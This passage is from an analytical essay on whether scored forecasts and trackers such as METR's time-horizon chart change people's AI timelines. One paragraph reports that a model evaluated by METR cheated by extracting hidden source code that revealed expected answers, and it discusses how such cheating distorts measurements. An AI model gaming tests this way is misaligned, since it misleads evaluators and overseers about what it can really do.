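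A third person's reaction is more useful here because it depended on the score. From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast various threats to humanity and were rewarded for accuracy and for persuading each other. Some of the questions were about MATH and MMLU. One participant cited the 12.7% predicted in Steinhardt's contest and the actual 50.3%, and took the difference as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

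This participant would have learned from Google's paper alone that an AI system could now solve half the problems, but not that paid forecasters had recently expected about one in eight. The participant used the size of the forecasters' error to correct a new forecast, which is possible only if somebody has kept the old one.

The score made the participant trust the forecasters less but find their record more useful, which doesn't quite fit the premise that scoring gives a forecast more weight. If a forecaster is always ten points too low, readers can add ten points, but if she is too low one year and too high the next, they can only widen their ranges. Readers can't tell from a single bad year which kind of forecaster she is.

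It is also unclear how much the warning changed the participant's forecasts. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that any system would score above 55% on MATH by 2024. They had missed Google's result, perhaps because some ran out of time. Their final forecasts were much higher, but learning about Google's model would have been enough reason to raise them.

### How the lesson changed in the second year

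By June 2023, the best score on MATH was 69.6%, and the best on MMLU was 86.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-4. Steinhardt had slightly overestimated the MATH score and underestimated the MMLU score, but both were well within his range. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters did worst, because GPT-4's MMLU score was far outside their range.

Hypermind's second miss on MMLU is some evidence against the view that scoring improves forecasts. The crowd had just seen its previous forecast for the same benchmark turn out too low. It also had a month more information than Steinhardt and Metaculus, and Steinhardt had publicly said that its median of 72.5% was too low because combining two existing methods would probably beat it. One participant suggested that some of the forecasts may have been old ones that nobody had updated. That participant, the best-informed forecaster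 in the contest, had known GPT-4's result for many months and stayed out of the MMLU question for that reason.

Steinhardt also compared these forecasts with those from FRI's tournament. The tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he judged its forecasts against those for 2024 on Metaculus, which were made with an extra year of information. Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of the MMLU result exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance of it exceeding the AI experts'. On MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. If the tournament forecasts had agreed with Metaculus, all four chances would have been about 5%, so the experts were clearly closer than the superforecasters.

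This reversed his earlier impression that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. He explained that the expert "forecasts" he was thinking of in 2022 came from hallway conversations. The tournament's experts gave formal numbers, with a small reward for accuracy, and experts who agree to do that may also be better forecasters than those who don't. He became somewhat more optimistic that experts could forecast well with a little training and the right incentives.

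The correction hasn't spread as widely as the original claim. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still says that experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters did, citing Steinhardt. Sarma and colleagues, who use the contest as a model for the tournaments they want, correctly report that Hypermind did worst and that Metaculus and Steinhardt did best. But they also write that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. Nobody had measured the researchers' calibration in the first year, because Steinhardt had no registered forecasts from researchers other than himself.

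So a score can become well known in a version its author has abandoned. Steinhardt's two reports would lead readers to opposite conclusions about whether to trust experts or forecasters on AI, and someone who learned about the contest from a later summary may not know there were two reports.

### One result, two timelines

A badly wrong benchmark forecast doesn't necessarily imply anything definite about when transformative AI will arrive. Lifland and another forecaster, Matthew Barnett, both wrote about how the MATH result affected their timelines, and they reacted very differently.

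Lifland came 70th of 146 in the contest's first year, despite missing badly on both MATH and MMLU. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, he moved his median for transformative AI from about 2060 to about 2050 and raised his probability of its arriving by 2036 from roughly 10% to 20%. He also moved his median for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, from 2047 to 2033, which was still eight years too late.

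He attributed only part of the ten years to the contest. He also mentioned Kokotajlo's work and some reflection on why he had resisted short timelines. But he thought he should now trust his own scepticism a bit less in general, and that reason did come from being scored. He could hardly have learned this about his own judgement from Google's paper if he had never committed himself to a number.

Lifland acknowledged that the method was "very brittle". He was adjusting intuitively, based on how surprised he felt, without a clear model of which abilities AI systems still lacked, and he suspected that very few people had a good enough model to do better. When a reader suggested that everyone should now expect human-level AI sooner because all the forecasts had erred in the same direction, he replied that this was too much to conclude from a few data points.

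In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (April 2022), Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against rapid progress. They listed seven milestones, including 90% on MATH, an IMO gold medal, a billion-dollar training run, and a robot that could reliably empty a dishwasher. They would win if no more than one had happened by the deadline, which was either the start of 2026, at even odds, or the start of 2030, at three to one in their favour.

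After the MATH result, Barnett put his chance of winning the 2026 bet at 50% and the 2030 bet at 25%. The bets break even at those probabilities, so he no longer expected to make money on either. But his median for AGI moved forward by only a few years.

Before making the bet, he had relied on descriptions of MATH as a difficult collection of competition problems. When he later downloaded it, he found that a large share of the problems needed little more than substituting numbers into a formula. The earlier record of 6.9% also badly understated what larger models could do, because it came from GPT-2, a small, old model. He concluded that the dataset was surprisingly easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

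A reader who expected to win the bet objected that this should still shorten Barnett's timeline, because it meant that existing models had hidden abilities. Barnett answered that he would have expected them to solve simple problems anyway. The reader offered to replace MATH with a harder test at the same odds. Barnett declined, partly because he couldn't think of a good one.

Both positions are reasonable. If a test turns out to be easier than its label suggests, a high score is weaker evidence of progress towards AGI. But people who forecast slow progress had also relied on the label, so their forecasts rested on a mistake. Someone has to read the questions to work out how much of the surprise was about AI and how much was about the dataset, because the score alone can't settle it.

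Barnett later changed his mind much more. In *Updating my AI timelines*, published in December 2022, his median for transformative AI was 2047, with about 2035 as the most likely year. He said in a later comment that his old median, for a radical transformation of the human condition, had been about 2070. One reason he gave for the change was that he now expected regulation to delay AI by three to ten years instead of twenty. He had also noticed almost everyone else moving towards shorter timelines, and he thought a large revision was appropriate even after allowing for a bandwagon effect.

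Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023, nearly three years early, and Besiroglu conceded that December. When Barnett reviewed the milestones, he decided that almost all had been poor choices, since existing trends already pointed towards several of them. He still thought he had been right about the dishwasher. The public bet clearly made him examine his reasoning, but the reasons he cites for his new timeline are other people's opinions and a fresh look at regulation, not a score.

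### The tournament's questions on AI

FRI published a larger set of results in September 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

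| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the IMO by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off, as Steinhardt had predicted. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, a reader who had trusted the groups equally should now favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same few language models were behind most of these results. If the four are treated as a single result, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1, which is a reason to lean towards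 the experts but not to ignore the superforecasters.

Across all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that extrapolated the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. FRI points out that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

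Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, including those from AI. The most accurate quarter did not favor either side, so these scores don't help in choosing between long-run views.

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, so the tournament can't show whether anyone changed their timeline in response to the scores. FRI reports no such change in its summary of the results. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. FRI could ask participants for their timelines just before it releases those scores and again afterwards. It could also send the scores to a random half of the participants before the rest.

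### Forecasts of 2025

The results of AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 were very different from those of the earlier contests. The 421 respondents came mostly from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with what happened.

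| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
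| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

After years of underestimating AI progress on benchmarks, forecasters had mostly caught up, at least those in this unusually bullish group. Their largest error was in forecasting revenue. The survey had given them an out-of-date figure for current revenue, but that explains only part of the error. Even if they had started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed it would triple, they would have forecast $19.2 billion.

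They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. The organisers had once expected to void that question, but they eventually resolved it yes. Many respondents had argued that AI systems would struggle to invent truly new threats. They also hadn't expected the systems to give non-experts meaningful help in creating a threat, which was the other way to reach the high level.

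People who expected HLMI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups' scores were too close to show which had forecast better. According to Epoch, better data might not settle this either, because people can disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. That is largely what divides Lifland from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. They could make identical forecasts for every benchmark in the table, get identical scores, and still expect AGI to arrive decades apart.

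Epoch's reviewer describes one change of mind in detail, which turned out to be mistaken. After o3's jump on FrontierMath, the reviewer concluded that systems would clearly pass 50% by the end of 2025, and considered even 75% a sensible forecast. Survey respondents who answered after o3 made a milder version of the same mistake, expecting slightly too much progress, whereas those who answered earlier had expected too little. The reviewer blames the error on reacting too strongly to o3 and on a mistaken idea of which problems would be hard for AI systems. This is useful advice for the next benchmark forecast, but the reviewer doesn't give a new date for HLMI. On SWE-bench Verified, where the median was somewhat too high, the reviewer sees little reason for forecasters as a whole to change their views.

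The AI Futures Project did better at connecting scores to dates when it graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027* in early 2026. For each measurable prediction, it calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. If the scenario had a measure rising by 20 points over some period and it actually rose by 13, the pace would be 65%. Overall progress was roughly that pace, slower than the scenario predicted, but most of the scenario's qualitative descriptions seemed about right, such as AI agents that impress people in demonstrations but struggle to find widespread use.

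The project then converted the grade into a forecast. In the scenario, AI systems go from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved the forecast to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The overall result depends heavily on how the individual grades are combined. If each prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median 84%. The forecasters preferred to average by category, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and they considered other measures more informative. That is a fair reason, but they were choosing how to score their own predictions. They also had to use their judgement to grade the scenario's descriptions. For example, they had predicted that the most extreme incidents of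 2023 and 2024 wouldn't recur, and they weren't sure whether an episode in which xAI's chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" counted against this, because users had partly provoked it. They admitted that some correct predictions had been easy, since they were already true when the scenario came out.

Kokotajlo and Lifland report longer timelines. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of programming had moved to 2029, and Lifland's to the early 2030s. But their timelines had lengthened during 2025, before they graded the full year, and both medians are later than the grade alone implies. They call the grading an additional forecasting method to use alongside their existing ones, which seems right. It let them compare reality with their scenario, but it doesn't seem to have been what changed their minds.

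### Who reports a change of mind

Most of these cases come from people who enjoy being scored. Lifland had forecast almost every Metaculus question for about a year, and Barnett had offered to pay strangers who proved him wrong. Among the people who reported changing their minds, only Steinhardt is clearly an established AI researcher. Researchers who saw the results but didn't change their expectations had no reason to write about it, and neither did anyone whose forecast had come true.

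Barnett's modest first update is valuable because few people announce that a famous result has barely changed their timeline. He might not have done so without a public bet that readers were asking about. If such reactions are common but seldom published, the written record makes scored forecasts look more persuasive than they are. Published updates may also lead other people to update. Barnett, for example, gave weight to the fact that almost everyone around him seemed to be updating.

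Written updates may also lean towards shorter timelines. In the interview *Alex Lawsen on forecasting AI progress*, Lawsen points out that evidence for rapid progress tends to arrive as large events, while the evidence against it is that nothing happens. People should lengthen their timelines slightly on every quiet day and shorten them by more when something big occurs, but they often forget about the quiet days.

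Suppose Ana thinks AI progress is either fast, with a startling result in 20% of months, or slow, with a startling result in 10% of months. She starts with even odds. A startling month should double the odds of fast progress, and a quiet month should reduce them by a ninth. After ten months with one startling result, she should give fast progress a 41% chance. If she forgets the quiet months, she will give it 67%.

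Open Philanthropy (2023), in a review of Metaculus' AI forecasts, describes an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions that had resolved by July 2021, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland cited this kind of evidence in 2022 as a reason not to read too much into MATH, though he thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average question. Steinhardt's four benchmarks became the standard example of forecasters underestimating AI, but the larger set of scores, which weakly suggested the opposite, is much less well known.

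## Progress trackers as a shared yardstick

Few people have changed their AI timelines because of a forecaster's score. Progress trackers may have more influence, because they measure AI systems directly and nobody has to wait for a forecast to resolve. The clearest case is METR's chart of time horizons, which is probably closer to common knowledge in the field than any other public record of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes the chart as an obsession among AI researchers, investors and industry watchers, and quotes a Stanford researcher who calls METR's measurements "hugely influential".

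### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI systems. METR then runs each AI model six times on every task and checks the results for cheating.

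Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, at which the chance of success is one-half, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 0.8. For example, if h were four hours and k were 1, the 80% horizon would be one hour.

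The horizon measures how hard a task is, rather than how long the AI system works on it. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the systems complete. METR warns that its times are for people who are new to a project, such as freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would often be much quicker.

### The values and the doubling times

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release, and the last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

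| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | METR's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
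| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The January values for recent models are somewhat too high. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The pace of growth depends on where the trend line starts.

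| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI systems will transform research once their horizon reaches a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is seven doublings from 16 hours. At the fastest of these rates, seven doublings would take about 20 months, and at the slowest nearly four years, so two forecasters could cite the same chart for very different dates.

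METR has since changed the yardstick again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new measurements and warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse when a task needs judgement. For instance, when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

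### Three forecasts that use the chart

The AI Futures Project relies on METR most openly. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the project as calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". When the project updated its timelines in April 2026, it named METR's doubling times as one of several reasons, and it put the current figure at 4 to 4.5 months. The chart therefore explains only part of the change in the forecast.

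Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a change of mind more fully. In early 2026 its author, who works on AI safety, raised their estimate of the chance that AI systems would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

The first reason is that several new models in a row had beaten the author's expectations, both on benchmarks and in other ways, and that the 50% horizon on METR's chart had doubled roughly every three and a half months in 2025. The author also mentions the large jump at the start of 2026, but calls the measurement unreliable.

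The second reason comes from using the models. The author wrote software to direct a group of AI agents and gave them two huge programming projects, each of which might take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents finished what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On a research task with less room for easy improvement, they made the equivalent of a few days' to just over a week's progress. The author also expected developers to use much more computing power for training in 2026, and expected larger gains from better software around the models.

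The post doesn't divide the 15 percentage points among these reasons, but most of the post is about the projects and similar demonstrations, which the author says showed AI systems doing things that had seemed further off. Using the models probably accounts for most of the 15 points. But the author reports the results in METR's unit, the 50% horizon. On programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the author estimates that this horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and had expected it to be only four times as long.

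The third case is a survey of many people. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), describes a round of its LEAP panel that ran from 20 April to 11 May. FRI asked the panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would achieve by the end of 2026. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for an 80% horizon of 8 hours |
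|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR posted a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was close to a level forecast for December.

The experts' forecasts were cautious even compared with the trend on the chart. At METR's three doubling times, an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours would have grown to about 3.7, 5.8 or 11 hours by the end of the year. (METR calculated these rates for the 50% horizon, but finds that the 80% horizon has grown at much the same pace.) The median expert's forecast was slightly below the lowest of these. Even at the slowest rate, the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours in August 2027. Most of the experts must have either expected the trend to slow or not used it. The 1.5-hour starting point was probably out of date too, because METR can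 take a long time to publish a measurement.

These forecasts don't show whether anyone changed their mind, so we can't tell from them how much the chart influenced people's answers. FRI could compare the answers it received before and after 8 May, although people who answer a survey in its last three days may differ from the rest.

In all three cases, people use METR's unit but reach different conclusions. The panel's three groups looked at the same measure, yet their dates for an eight-hour horizon differ by up to nine years. The Redwood author thinks METR's tasks greatly understate what AI systems can do on one kind of work, while others think they overstate what the systems can do in general. The shared unit at least lets them say how far apart they are. A claim that AI is "20 times better at this kind of work" is much easier to test than a claim that it's surprisingly good.

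This partly supports the premise that tracking gives published forecasts more weight. A forecaster who cites METR can show where her starting point came from, and readers can check it. But she still has to choose a doubling time and decide what length of task matters herself.

### What a 50% success rate shows

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, thinks people read far too much into results at the 50% success threshold. After METR posted the result for Mythos, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there was plenty of room left at an 80% success rate, and more at 95%. He thinks reliability is the main problem with these systems, and that a measure based on only 50% success doesn't address it.

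A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. If Mythos's 50% horizon is 16 hours and its 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, extrapolating the fitted curve gives rough estimates of half an hour for its 95% horizon and four minutes for its 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

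METR's defence is that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If that continues, a stricter standard delays when models reach a given task length but doesn't change the trend. With a doubling time of four months, Mythos's successors would take about nine and a half months to go from 50% to 80% success at any given length, and more than two and a half years to go from 50% to 99%. The longer delay would matter to a company that wants to leave an AI system in charge of payments, but it is fairly small for a timeline that runs to 2047.

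A model with a 50% success rate can also be reliable on some tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on it for those. When mistakes are easy to detect, as in the Redwood author's projects, the AI system can keep trying until its work passes the tests. A 50% success rate is much less useful when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

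The assumption that all the horizons grow together may not hold outside METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates for AI agents on the company's own research work.

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve fitted to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are uncertain because each curve is fitted to only two figures, and both 80% values lie far below the range those figures cover. But if the pattern is real, reliable performance is barely improving, which makes Marcus's objection more serious than a nine-month delay.

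Naam makes a similar argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using a longer series of OpenAI's figures. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he also gets an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, and about nine minutes at Google. Forecasts on METR's scale are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of this gap could be expected because a specialist may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times, but even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four.

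The Redwood author, by contrast, puts the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen work inside AI companies at a factor of only two or three. Much of the disagreement may come from comparing different success rates. Some may also come from METR's tasks themselves, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR has found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Witkin adds that few of METR's tasks punish mistakes or require careful use of limited resources, and that none involve working with others.

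An error in the human times would affect the trend less. Witkin says METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people. If those people all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would not change. The doubling time would be wrong only if METR misjudged long tasks by more than short ones.

### How the yardstick fails

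That kind of error is quite possible. January's set had only 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. The other lengths are estimates. To locate the curve, METR also needs tasks that a model fails, and the newest models fail very few. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying that they "really mean it" when they call the measurement "extremely noisy."

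One participant in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, an online discussion of Claude Opus 4.5, checked an earlier METR value by estimating the model's horizon from its results on other benchmarks, and found that METR's value was the outlier. The check is sensible, although the other benchmarks may be the ones that are wrong.

Cheating by models makes the measurement harder still. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got three very different horizons depending on how it counted such attempts.

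Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, 30 of them by cheating. If METR counts the cheating as failure, the success rate is 30%. If it drops those attempts, the rate is 43%, and if it counts them as successes, 60%. The 50% horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first two methods and longer under the third. Each method is reasonable for some purpose. A company that wants finished work should treat cheating as failure, but someone worried about what the model could do if it tried may not want to assume that it would have failed without cheating.

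A benchmark can also lose its value after years of use. OpenAI helped create the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, but in February 2026 it published an audit and withdrew its support. It had found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It had also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

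The audit affects at least one forecasting score in the public record, that of AI Digest's respondents, who expected 88% and seemed too optimistic. At least 82 of the 500 problems had faulty tests, so an AI system that failed all of those and solved every other problem would score about 84%. It could score higher by happening to write what the tests expected or by remembering the answers, but the respondents weren't trying to predict either. They may have judged AI ability correctly but overestimated the benchmark score because of the faulty tests.

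### What to do with beliefs based on a faulty measure

When a shared measure turns out to be faulty, researchers can work out how much the fault should change their timelines. If the horizon doubles every four months, a twofold error in measuring it moves a forecast by four months. The same calculation works for the other problems.

| Problem | Size | Change in a forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's correction of March 2026 | Up to 20% | About 1 month |
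| New task set, for GPT-5 | 55% | 2.5 months |
| An 80% standard instead of 50%, for Mythos | 5 times | 9.5 months |
| Interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from end to end | 13 times | 15 months |
| Naam's gap for work inside OpenAI | 33 times | 20 months |

With a doubling time of seven months, each change would be 75% larger. The first two are too small to matter to most people. The last would matter to anyone who expects AI systems to take over research in 2027, but not much to someone who expects it in 2050. An error in the doubling time can matter more than any of these changes. METR's new tasks alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the AI systems hadn't changed.

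Someone who shortened a timeline by several years because of the single value for Claude Opus 4.6 should therefore reverse most of that change, while someone who relied on six years of growth has less to reconsider. Writing down the reason at the time makes a forecast easier to revise. A researcher who noted that she expects HLMI by 2035 "mainly because of the 89-day doubling time" knows what to revisit, but if she remembers only the year, she may keep it long after she has stopped trusting the evidence.

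She should also ask what else supports the belief. METR's tasks and the Redwood author's projects also suggest that AI systems have become much better at programming, so the failure of SWE-bench Verified is a poor reason to doubt it. She should, however, stop treating a score of 80% on that benchmark as four-fifths of a software engineer's work.

The community will then need other measures, which may be less public. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. On 5 November it published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on the company's internal index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

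That report seems to have changed many people's expectations. This puzzled the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), because OpenAI and Anthropic had already been saying much the same about themselves. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he asks whether people really needed METR's staff to believe it. Perhaps they did, because readers have good reason to discount a company's claims about its own progress, and an outside measurement can give the same claim more weight. The reaction to the report is some of the best evidence for the premise, though the report also contained new results from unreleased models, which would have been news from any source. But Anthropic had METR redact some of the key findings, so readers can't check them as they can the time-horizon data, which METR publishes with its code.

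## Experiments that show people other people's forecasts

The fifth premise in the argument for public prediction records is that the records have changed AI timelines. New forecasts and new AI systems tend to appear together, but an experiment can separate their effects by randomly choosing which researchers see a forecast. Researchers who see it and those who don't will still hear about the same new models, so a difference between the two groups is probably due to the forecast.

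Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether seeing other people's forecasts changes AI researchers' timelines. The closest studies tested members of the public, showed participants arguments instead of forecasts, or measured beliefs about risk instead of dates.

### Giving the public a date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closest to the right design. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read a passage in which experts predicted that AI and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Each of these groups saw a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth group saw none. Everyone then estimated when automation would eliminate their own job and other people's, said how much they worried about it, and rated policies such as retraining and a universal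 basic income.

The earlier dates didn't increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, people who had read any of the dates were more concerned about technological unemployment than those who had read none, but they wanted the same policies. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 passage significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. People's estimates of when automation would happen, the closest thing in the study to a timeline, hardly changed.

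Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a date two years away. This makes sense if readers judge a source by what it tells them. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the experts in the passage are careful. She thinks careful experts would name a date as early as 2026 only 2% of the time, and careless ones 20% of the time. After reading "2026", she should be only 29% sure that they are careful. If she instead reads "2060", and thinks careful experts would name that date 20% of the time and careless ones 2%, she should be 98% sure. Readers can therefore largely discount a forecast that is far from what they expect, even if it is right.

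However, Menon and Zhang didn't test whether credibility explained the result. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* describes the worry as one about job loss within the next decade, and a credible forecast of 2060 gives people little reason to worry about that. The result could easily be luck, because comparing three groups with a control group at the usual 5% level produces at least one false positive up to 14% of the time.

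The study's null results can't rule out small effects either. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. With opinion on a policy evenly split, a difference between two groups would have to be nearly six percentage points to be statistically significant.

AI researchers might react differently from the public. They have more evidence of their own, so they should give an outsider's forecast less weight. But they are also better at telling a careful forecaster from a careless one, and a real prediction record would give them a score for judging the forecaster. Menon and Zhang's readers had only a passage about experts.

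### Giving AI experts an argument

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested people who work on AI. Field emailed about 1,090 of them, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

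Three of the texts were warnings. One was by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and another was Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. The third was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes very rapid progress in the near future. The fourth text, the control, was a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI that didn't mention AGI or human extinction.

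Participants became slightly more concerned about AI risk after reading, but Field found no significant change. He thinks experts may have coherent worldviews that a short text can't shift. That could be true, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If a person's two ratings of a statement had a correlation of 0.8, one text would have to move its readers about half a point more than another for the difference to be significant. Very few five-minute readings could change an expert's opinion that much.

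The low response rate, about 10%, matters less for the comparison between texts, because Field assigned them at random, but it makes the result harder to apply to AI researchers in general. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship where Field did the work, and they had probably seen these arguments before.

The study also tested arguments about risk rather than forecasts. One of the nine statements, "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", was about timing, and 42% of participants agreed with it before the reading. But someone could bring her timeline forward by ten years without changing her answer if she was already worried or still thought AGI was too far off.

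Some of the written comments are more informative about forecasts than the ratings are. When Field asked what was implausible in the reading, one participant complained that it extrapolated naively from a graph, and another compared it to predictions that computers would match the brain once they had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. Both seem to have read Aschenbrenner. They objected to inferring a date from a trend, and a reader has to accept that same inference before METR's chart can change her timeline.

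### Four months with the other side's forecasts

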